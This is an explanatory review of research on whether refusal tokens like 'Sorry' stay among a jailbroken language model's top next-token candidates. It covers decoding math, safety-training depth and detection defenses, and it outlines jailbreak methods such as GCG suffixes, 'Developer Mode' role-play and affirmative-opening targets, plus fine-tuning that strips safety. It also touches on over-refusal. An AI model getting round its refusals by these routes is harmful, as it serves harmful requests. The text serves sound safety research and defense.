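# Refusal and disclaimer tokens among a jailbroken language model's top next-token candidates

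## How does a language model choose its next word, and what does a jailbreak change?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. When one succeeds, the answer opens with something like "Sure, here is", and the visible text may contain no hint of a refusal. But at the step where the model produces "Sure", words that could have begun a refusal, such as "Sorry", often score among its top few candidates. Researchers have found this mostly in open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside the network), and they have built defenses that move those refusal words into first place. It is less clear whether the high scores of these words also show that the model still recognizes the request as harmful. Both the defenses and this question depend on how a model turns scores into words.

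### From scores to probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but some words split, so "apologize" may begin with the token "apolog". *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how a model responds to a question. The software cuts the text into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers and runs these through the network. The network produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

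The raw score is the token's logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2} + \dots + e^{u_V}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. The whole set of these probabilities is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for": logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

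Note that the word with the negative logit still gets 8%. It has to get something, because $e^u$ is positive for every number $u$, however far below zero. Softmax therefore gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. (A computer may round a tiny one down to nothing, but the formula never does.)

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind one of the best-known defenses, reports that a sequence like "Sorry, I cannot" has a non-zero probability under several jailbreaks. This isn't useful evidence, because the same is true after a harmless request. The informative part of the observation is how high the refusal tokens rank. A token's rank is its place when all tokens are sorted by probability, with 1 the most likely, so a refusal token ranked third out of tens of thousands would be a meaningful finding.

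Rank has a limitation too, since it ignores how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. The second-ranked token might have a probability of 0.4 or 0.0004. Logits are better for comparing probabilities, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_i / p_j = e^{u_i - u_j}$. A gap of 2.3 makes one token about ten times as likely as the other, and a gap of 6.9 makes it about a thousand times as likely.

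### From probabilities to a word

After the network produces the distribution, a token is chosen from it in a separate step called decoding, which can be done in several ways. Suppose a jailbroken model is about to write the first token of its response. The second column below gives an invented distribution for that token, and the other columns show the chance that each token gets picked under four decoding settings.

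| Token | Model's probability | Greedy | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| "I" | 0.08 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.052 |
| "As" | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| "Here" | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all others together | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so this model will write "Sure" every time, barring small hardware differences. It won't pick "Sorry" instead, whether that token's probability is 0.05 or 0.0000005.

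The opposite policy is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. "Sorry" then comes up once in twenty tries on average, and has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent tries. Safety aside, plain random sampling can also derail the text into gibberish. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely but together likely enough to cause this. The software therefore usually cuts off the tail first, setting the probabilities of those tokens to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1.

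Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 3 it keeps "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", which have a combined probability of 0.93, so the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.93, or about 0.054. With k = 2, "Sorry" is excluded. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.85, "Sorry" is excluded because "Sure" and "I" already reach 0.88. At p = 0.95 the set needs four tokens and includes "Sorry". At p = 0.80 the set contains only "Sure", so top-p gives the same result as greedy decoding. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that greedy decoding is the limiting case of this kind of truncation, in which only the most likely token is kept.

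Whether a high-ranking refusal token can be sampled depends on which of the two methods is used. If a stronger jailbreak pushed "Sure" to 0.97 and left "Sorry" in second place at 0.01, top-p at 0.95 would never pick "Sorry", while top-k with k = 3 would pick it about once in a hundred tries.

Another setting, temperature, is a number $t$ by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the top token and values above 1 spread it more evenly, but the order of the tokens stays the same. If the software keeps the five named tokens from the table and sets $t$ to 2, the probability of "Sure" drops to 0.52 and that of "Sorry" rises to 0.13.

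Measurements on real models show that these random draws can change whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. He ran each request twenty times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures. A second model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats, or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the twenty runs. Sampling doesn't explain all of this variation, since between 5% and 12% of requests changed label even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes those changes to hardware rounding and labeling noise. In the one model he examined by topic, Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which may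 well have little to do with danger. Still, for that model the share of requests with changing labels rose from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 23.6% at a temperature of 1.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding and the compliant opening ranks lower among the candidates. Across seven models, sampling at a temperature of 2 preserved 91.9% of those refusals on average. For between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer that did not refuse. A lower-ranked opening, whether it refuses or complies, can therefore still be selected if the decoding method allows it.

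### Why the first token matters so much

Once the software has picked a token, that token joins the context, and the network computes the next distribution from the prompt and the new token together. A response of $n$ tokens has a probability equal to a product of $n$ factors,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and every factor after the first depends on what came before it. After "Sorry", a comma and then "but I cannot" become likely. After "Sure", the likely continuation is "here is". The two openings differ by one token, and the texts that follow may have nothing in common.

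*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) generalizes this into the hypothesis that sampling certain individual tokens instead of an alternative leads to dramatically different later text. Tests on GPT-3.5 across seven evaluation tasks supported the hypothesis, and some of these tokens were as unremarkable as a space character. *Forking Fast* (2026) finds that the mix of likely outcomes typically stays the same or drifts slowly over long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

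Refusals tend to diverge from other responses early, because they open with stock phrases. Howard and colleagues use this to detect them. Their method starts generating a greedy response and checks it, token by token, against a list of known refusal openings, and it can usually rule out a refusal within a few tokens. It may need more than one token because the first can be ambiguous. A response that starts with "I" might continue as "I cannot help" or "I can help", and one that starts with "As" might continue as "As an AI" or "As requested". In the invented distribution, "I", "Sorry" and "As" have a combined probability of 0.16. If "Sorry" always led to a refusal and the other two never did, plain sampling would produce a refusal 5% of the time. If all three always did, it would produce one 16% of the time. The first-token probabilities alone can't narrow that range. The opening also doesn't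 fix the rest of the response, since every token again has some probability above zero at each later step.

### Where the refusals come from

Developers train a base model only to predict text, mostly from the web. Given a question, it may well continue with another question. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses. One example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook pairs a request for someone's social security number with a reply that begins "I'm sorry". In preference alignment, they show the model two responses to the same request and make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In one of the textbook's examples, a parent wants the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The preferred reply begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". Training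 on such pairs shifts the first-token distribution for requests like this toward "Sorry" and away from "Sure".

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used rank to measure how much the extra training changes a model's token choices. They had a chat model (the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2) write greedy answers to 1,000 queries, then looked up where the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. Many of the exceptions were stylistic, and words of caution such as "sorry", "cannot", "apolog" and "However" were prominent among them.

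"Sorry" and "cannot" are refusal tokens, which commonly begin or continue a refusal. "However" is more often a disclaimer token, which starts a warning or caveat and can appear in an answer that otherwise complies, as in the partial answers that Larsen counted separately. Researchers use these terms loosely. Xu and colleagues, for example, use "safety disclaimer" for "Sorry" and for whole refusals.

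### What a jailbreak changes

The person writing a jailbreak can usually change the prompt but has no access to the weights or the decoding settings. Changing the prompt changes the logits, and Xu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimization problem of finding the input that maximizes the probability of a response with the desired opening. The usual target is an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", because a model that has begun that way tends to continue in the same way.

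Some jailbreak prompts contain optimized strings, which an algorithm finds by trial and error, often using the model's own gradients to decide which token to swap next. These strings can look like nonsense. Other prompts use role-play, which puts the request in a story or assigns the model a character. Others disguise the request, for example by translating it into another language or drawing a key word out of keyboard characters. Xu and colleagues also count changes to the decoding settings as a jailbreak, but these leave the prompt and its logits unchanged and affect only how the next token is drawn.

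Under greedy decoding, an attack only has to make a compliant token more likely than the refusal tokens, which can stay near the top of the list. In the invented distribution, "Sure" is sixteen times as likely as "Sorry", a logit gap of about 2.8, so adding that much to the logit of "Sorry" would make the two equally likely. Someone who reads only the finished answer can't distinguish this model from one in which "Sorry" had dropped to rank 30,000.

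The invented numbers follow a real pattern. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with the chat model Vicuna-7B under an optimized-text attack. The model complies, and "Sure" is by far the most likely next word, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can begin a refusal, rank just below it.

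## What has been observed in the token rankings of jailbroken models?

The Vicuna-7B example is the first figure in the SafeDecoding paper. The attack it shows, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), optimizes a string at the end of the request to make an affirmative opening likely, so "Sure" predictably ranks first. Xu and colleagues were more interested in "I", "Sorry" and "As", which rank just below it.

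SafeDecoding claims in its abstract that refusal wording still ranks "among the top tokens" during a jailbreak, and its defense relies on this. The claim could have been false, because softmax guarantees only that a refusal keeps a non-zero probability, not a high rank. The paper analyzes existing models under four attacks, but the evidence it shows for this claim is a figure for Vicuna. It has no table showing how often a refusal token reaches the top five or the top fifty, its typical rank, or how these vary by attack and model.

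Xu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the refusal tokens reveal "an inherent awareness of the model of jailbreak attacks". The figure doesn't support this inference because it has no comparison with harmless prompts. If "I" and "As" also rank just below "Sure" for those prompts, their position isn't evidence of awareness. They add in the caption that the model would reject the request if decoding picked one of these tokens. That is plausible for "Sorry", but less so for "I" and "As", which are ambiguous.

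### Which tokens count?

To work out how likely a refusal is, one has to follow each opening further and multiply the probabilities along the way. In the invented distribution above, "I" ranked second with a probability of 0.08. Suppose that after "I" the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.40 and "can" a probability of 0.30, and that after "I can" it gives "'t" a probability of 0.90. (Many tokenizers split "can't" after "can", so even the second token may leave the matter open.) Then

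$$P(\text{I cannot}) = 0.08 \times 0.40 = 0.032$$

$$P(\text{I can't}) = 0.08 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \approx 0.022$$

Together these come to about 0.054, so roughly two thirds of the probability of "I" leads to a refusal. On another prompt, "I" could have the same probability of 0.08 and the same second place, but "cannot" might follow it with a probability of only 0.01, and "'t" might follow "I can" with a probability of only 0.02. The total would then be about 0.0013, making a refusal about 40 times less likely even though the first-token ranking is identical.

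Instead of choosing refusal words by hand, researchers can compare a chat model with its base model and see which words the extra training made more likely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The chat model first wrote a full response to each of a set of harmful questions. The researchers then ran both models over that same response and recorded, at every position, the probability that each model gave to every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token $v$ is the average difference,

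$$d(v) = \text{average of } \left[\, p_{\text{chat}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v) \,\right]$$

taken over all questions and positions. They call the 50 tokens with the highest scores "safety tokens". The top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

Out of context, only "cannot" looks like part of a refusal. The others are mostly pieces of sentences like "I'm sorry, but I can't provide that", and they are very common in harmless text. "Sorry" isn't in the top ten, probably because the score compares the two models after the same preceding words, and a base model may well also give "sorry" a high probability after "I'm" in a reply to a harmful question.

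To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed their logits while the model responded to harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with no jailbreak attached. One condition added 5 to the logits of all 50 tokens at every step, which multiplies their odds against any other token by $e^5$, or about 148. Another set the logits to minus one billion, so the model could never produce them. They repeated this with randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer.

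| Change to the logits | 50 safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The drop to 0.5% is large, but its cause is less clear. A random token usually has a tiny probability, and multiplying it by 148 changes almost nothing, since one in ten million becomes about one in 67,000. A comma or an "I" often has a probability of several percent, and the same boost would raise a token from 5% to about 89% if no other likely token received it. The boosted model might therefore have refused, or it might have produced broken text full of commas, which a judge looking for harmful content would also count as safe. Boosting 50 equally common words unrelated to refusals would have been a better control than boosting random tokens.

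The blocking test also gives limited support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the aligned model's safety depends strongly on the 50 tokens. Blocking "I", "can" and "cannot" reduced the share of safe responses only from 66.5% to 58.5%, so most of them didn't need these words. The test also appears to have used the base model. Wang and colleagues call the tested model Qwen2.5-7B, their name for the base model, and 33.5% of its responses were unsafe before blocking, compared with 3.0% for the chat version on the same benchmark.

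They also fine-tuned the chat model on math problems with some harmful examples mixed in. The average probability of the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell, and so did the share of safe responses. Their method, PACT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the probabilities of these tokens. With 500 harmful examples among 5,000, the attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, was 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.5% with PACT. The choice of tokens explains only part of the effect. When they tested the method's components on a different task, applying the penalty to the safety tokens instead of the whole vocabulary lowered the rate from 73.0% to 69.0%, and giving more weight to higher-scoring tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in reference probabilities that the original model computes without the user's prompt.

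Scoring a whole phrase is a more direct way around the ambiguity of single tokens. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how benign fine-tuning can undo safety training, does this with "I can't fulfill that request." in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compares 658 rewritten prompts, none of which led to a detectable refusal, with their original versions. The average log-probability of "I can't" was −22.3 on the originals (a probability of about 2 in 10 billion) and −5.9 on the rewritten prompts (about 1 in 360). The full sentence was more probable on the rewritten prompt in 99.7% of pairs. These prompts are fine-tuning data, not jailbreaks, but they show how much the probability of a refusal can vary when the visible answers contain no refusal.

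One fixed sentence will still miss refusals with different wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of a set $S$ of refusal phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of phrase $y$. The result depends on which phrases are on the list. If one phrase is the beginning of another, the sum counts the longer one twice. The list in this paper includes "No,", which could also begin a cooperative answer to a yes-or-no question.

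### How far the first token can stand in for a refusal

Many researchers use the first token anyway, because they can get its probabilities from a single pass through the network. This works well for plain requests to some models. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. "I" averaged 0.95 on the harmful requests, because this model nearly always refuses with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On the harmless requests, the probability was much more spread out, and the top token, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

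A refusal-like first token doesn't necessarily mean that the request was dangerous. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) plots the first-token log-probabilities of three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and finds that refusals form a cluster separate from ordinary answers. Some ordinary requests landed close to the refusals. Most of these had a missing part, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, and the models were about to explain that they couldn't help, for reasons unrelated to safety.

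Scoring a short phrase instead of only the first token doesn't fully solve the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of the three-token phrase "I can't", combining the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the model's refusals across 11,000 labeled prompts. But on a balanced sample, the measure's AUROC was only 0.764, where guessing would give 0.5. This means that in nearly a quarter of pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, "I can't" was more likely after the answered one.

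A successful jailbreak usually changes the first word of a model's response, but there are exceptions. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) examined pairs in which a model refused a plain request but complied with a jailbroken version of it, using attacks from a collection covering 35 methods. Both responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82 of 1,504 pairs (5.5%) for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. These matches were concentrated in a few attack methods, where they were very common.

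In two of their examples, "I" ranked first but the model still complied. One attack tells the model to act in a "Developer Mode". The response starts with "I cannot fulfill your request", but its second part, labeled as the developer-mode output, begins "Sure, here". The other prompt asks for three pieces of writing numbered with Roman numerals and hides the harmful request in the second. The response begins with "I" because "I." is the number one. Measuring the whole phrase "I cannot" would still have misclassified the developer-mode response as a refusal.

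Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found two kinds of error when they scored responses by looking for refusal phrases. A Qwen 72B chat model they had altered to suppress refusals wrote that it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, but then gave harmful content. Altered versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B produced responses with neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content.

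### How jailbreaks change the distribution

If refusal tokens compete with "Sure" after a jailbreak, the first-token distribution should be less concentrated than after a harmless request. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. They measured the entropy of the first token, which is higher when the probability is spread across more candidates. Harmless prompts usually produced one or two likely candidates, while attacks produced more candidates and higher entropy. They trained a classifier on the 50 highest log-probabilities at each of the first five positions, and it detected attacks effectively in Llama 2 and Vicuna. It also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, much larger models that expose only some of their scores.

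This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' account, but entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability. It would be the same if "Here", "Certainly" and "Of" replaced "I", "Sorry" and "As" in the ranking with the same probabilities.

The pattern also isn't universal. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the probability of the top-ranked token, and tested it on hand-written jailbreaks and on AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. In the table, a score of 1 means the top token was always more likely after a harmless prompt than after a jailbreak, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means no difference.

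| Model | AutoDAN | Hand-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Jailbreaks usually lowered the probability of the top token on Llama 2, but AutoDAN raised it on Vicuna. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the jailbroken prompt had the more probable top token in about 95% of comparisons with harmless prompts. A more probable top token leaves less probability for all the other tokens combined, so "Sorry" could still rank second, but its probability might be tiny. The SafeDecoding figure also uses a Vicuna model, but it shows only one GCG example, which can't represent jailbreaks in general even for that family. Candogan and colleagues' result on entropy is hard to reconcile with the Vicuna results, although the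 two groups used different attacks and different harmless prompts.

The difference in entropy may continue past the first token. *Safety Instincts* (2025) finds that entropy stays low throughout refusals but is higher and more variable throughout unsafe answers. However, entropy doesn't show which tokens are competing.

### Counts from diffusion models

The closest thing to a count of refusal tokens in unsafe answers comes from diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The model starts with a response made entirely of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, fixes a few of those predictions in place, and repeats until no blanks remain. Researchers can therefore see which token ranks first at a position before the model fixes a token there.

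In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), the group that developed PACT, tracked refusals in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. As they had for PACT, they found refusal tokens by comparing each model with its base version, but this time they removed tokens that were also likely after harmless prompts. They then checked whether any refusal token ever ranked first at any of the first 16 positions of the response. They also measured the longest run of steps in which the combined probability of the refusal tokens stayed above a small threshold.

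| Model and outcome | A refusal token ranked first | The model committed to one | Average duration in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Nearly every unsafe answer had a refusal token in first place at some point, but almost none of these tokens appeared in the text. This is weaker evidence than it looks that jailbroken models stay close to refusing. With 16 positions and many steps, a refusal token has hundreds of chances to come first. The list for Dream also includes "really", "information" and "Important", which are common outside refusals. The filter didn't remove them because the harmless prompts were programming tasks, whose answers seldom contain such words. The comparison covers only safe and unsafe answers to harmful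 prompts, so it doesn't show how often the same tokens would come first in answers to ordinary questions. The difference in duration is more informative, since both rows for a model use the same token list.

A second study of diffusion models does include ordinary questions, and its results are less favorable to the idea. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided the total probability of 36 refusal tokens by that of 32 compliance tokens such as "sure" and "here", using the probabilities from before the model had fixed any token. With no jailbreak, this ratio was 5 to 11 times as high for harmful requests as for harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

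Two jailbreaks that place text inside the response region removed or reversed this difference. With PAD, which inserts structural phrases at regular intervals, the figure fell to between 37% and 49%. With DIJA, which mixes harmful text with blanks for the model to fill in, it fell to between 15% and 23%, meaning that refusal tokens were usually weaker relative to compliance tokens than after a harmless request. This may be partly because more than half of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Still, the result is direct evidence that not every successful jailbreak leaves an elevated refusal signal at the start.

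The two studies test some of the same models and share one attack. Their results can both be true, because a refusal token can briefly rank first somewhere in the response even when refusal tokens had little total probability at the start. Neither result carries over directly to an ordinary language model, which cannot revise its prediction. Under greedy decoding, a refusal token that ranks first becomes part of the answer.

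### What a proper measurement would need

A good test of the SafeDecoding observation would begin with jailbreaks that succeed, and a single response isn't enough to establish that. Larsen found that judging a prompt by one sampled response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and he recommends at least three samples, or ten or more for decisions about deployment. The decoding method also matters. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) defines jailbreak testing as determining whether a given model, prompt and decoding strategy together produce a harmful response with at least a chosen probability. A similar test could measure how likely a jailbroken model is to refuse under the settings that people actually use.

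For each successful jailbreak, researchers would record the rank and probability of the refusal tokens and the total probability of a broad set of refusal phrases. They would need to choose the words separately for each model. When Bach and colleagues tried different lists, five well-chosen tokens separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a list of synonyms that left out the model's usual refusal words.

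Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, prompted models to classify whether they would refuse or comply with a query, and used the score of the "refuse" option as a refusal probability. This score is convenient for comparing defenses, but it shouldn't be taken as the probability that a model's response will begin with a refusal, because a model could choose "refuse" in the classification and still begin its actual response with "Sure".

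The harmless baseline needs the most care. A jailbreak may wrap a request in several paragraphs of role-play, so comparing it with a short everyday question would mix the effect of the wrapper with that of the harmful content. A better comparison would keep the wrapper and replace only the request, for instance by asking the same "Developer Mode" character how to bake bread. If "Sorry" ranked third for the harmful request and 3,000th for the bread request, the wrapper would be unlikely to explain the difference. If it ranked third for both, the model might be reacting only to the role-play. Researchers would have to repeat these tests across attacks and models, because the results for Llama 2 and Vicuna already support different conclusions.

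Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so a refusal may come hundreds of tokens after the first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and generates ten new continuations from there. This shows where a refusal becomes more or less likely, but it doesn't measure token ranks. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a classifier on the models' internal activations to estimate how close they are to refusing. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, that estimate fell sharply over the last few tokens before the final answer. A ranking recorded only at the first token of the reasoning would miss such a fall, so researchers would also need one at the first token of the answer.

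## Why do refusal tokens stay near the top after a jailbreak?

When "Sorry" ranks third behind "Sure" after a jailbreak, we need to explain why its score was high enough to compete and why the attack didn't lower it further. Safety training, the stock wording of refusals and the contents of pre-training data all help explain the high score. How far the attack lowers it depends mainly on what the attacker is trying to achieve. Most of the evidence comes from plain harmful requests to open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so applying it to jailbroken prompts takes some inference.

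### Safety training changes few positions

When Lin and colleagues looked up where base models rank the tokens that their chat versions choose, 92.2% of the Llama 2 chat model's tokens were in the base model's top three. They called the remaining positions "shifted". These made up less than 8% of the total in all three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models they compared, which included Vicuna and a Mistral model, and "cannot" and "However" were among the tokens that shifted often. (The comparison behind the PACT token list, by Wang and colleagues, is a newer variant that uses probabilities instead of ranks.)

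The differences were largest near the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 in the base model, and the probability the base model gave it kept rising through the answer. Lin and colleagues also got base models to behave much like assistants without further training, by giving them general instructions and three sample answers that ended with summaries and safety disclaimers.

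This suggests that the extra training often changes which of several plausible tokens ranks first but leaves the alternatives in place. If so, a compliant opening would still be available, and a jailbreak might need only a modest change in scores to move it back to first place. Refusal words fit this pattern less well because, where they shifted, the base model had ranked them fourth or lower, so training had to raise them at least three places. The queries were a general mix from nine datasets, so the 92.2% isn't an estimate for harmful requests.

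Training can raise a token's rank without making it the top token. In the invented distribution from earlier, "Sure" is sixteen times as likely as "Sorry". Suppose safety training had multiplied the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by 100 on this prompt. Without that training, "Sure" would have been 1,600 times as likely, and the probability of "Sorry" would have been about 0.0005, low enough for many other tokens to outrank it. A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the trained weights, so part of this increase may remain.

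Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response the effect of training is concentrated. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a chat model and its base model, the divergence at one position is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

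where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the chat model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76.

Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the answers, so both models in a pair were predicting the same text. Each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's much more at the first few tokens of an answer than at later ones. They call this shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the response.

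One explanation is the way developers train models. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and it would be unnatural to write one that begins with harmful instructions and then backs out. Preference training also rarely covers this case, because it scores responses that the model itself produces. Once those reliably open with a refusal, hardly any contain a harmful opening to penalize.

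The effect is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. A jailbreak prompt can't change the weights, but this result supports the idea that a change concentrated at the start of the response is enough to restore compliance.

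### Most refusals begin with the same few words

Chat models vary the wording of their refusals very little. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable", so both models almost always started with "I".

This uniformity raises the rank of refusal tokens. Suppose a jailbroken model still has a 10% chance of opening with a refusal, and "Sure" has most of the remaining probability. If every refusal starts with "I", that token has a probability of at least 10% and probably ranks second. If fifty different openings shared the same 10% equally, each would have only 0.2%, and all of them might rank below dozens of harmless openings. Uniform wording may also explain why a list of only five well-chosen tokens worked so well in Bach and colleagues' tests.

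Stock phrases may also tie refusals to surface features of the prompt. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each response in a safety-training dataset into a stock refusal and a rationale for it. They found that the stock refusals made models rely on superficial cues, which can lead a model to refuse a question about where to "shoot a good photo". Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

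Kim and Kim studied over-refusal, but their result may also apply to jailbreaks. If a risky word in the prompt is enough to make "I cannot" more likely, then a jailbreak that wraps the original request in other text will often do the same, because it still contains that word. Refusal tokens should rank lower after attacks that translate the request or disguise its key words.

The first words of a refusal also strongly influence the rest of the response, even in a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues forced two base models to begin their responses to the harmful instructions with a given phrase, then let them continue. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

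| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no forced opening, the chat versions gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time, so the longest phrase made the base models almost as safe as the chat models on this test. Longer phrases probably work better because they leave fewer ways to continue into an answer. For example, "I cannot" could still become "I cannot stress enough how important it is to". Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training can take a shortcut by promoting only a few opening words, because the base model can already continue them into a full refusal.

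Their test used only harmful instructions, but a forced opening would probably make the model refuse harmless ones too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a cue made of the tokens "I" and "sorry" led an Olmo base model to refuse both unsafe requests and safe ones, including one about stopping a Python process. A refusal after a forced opening is therefore weak evidence that the model recognizes harm.

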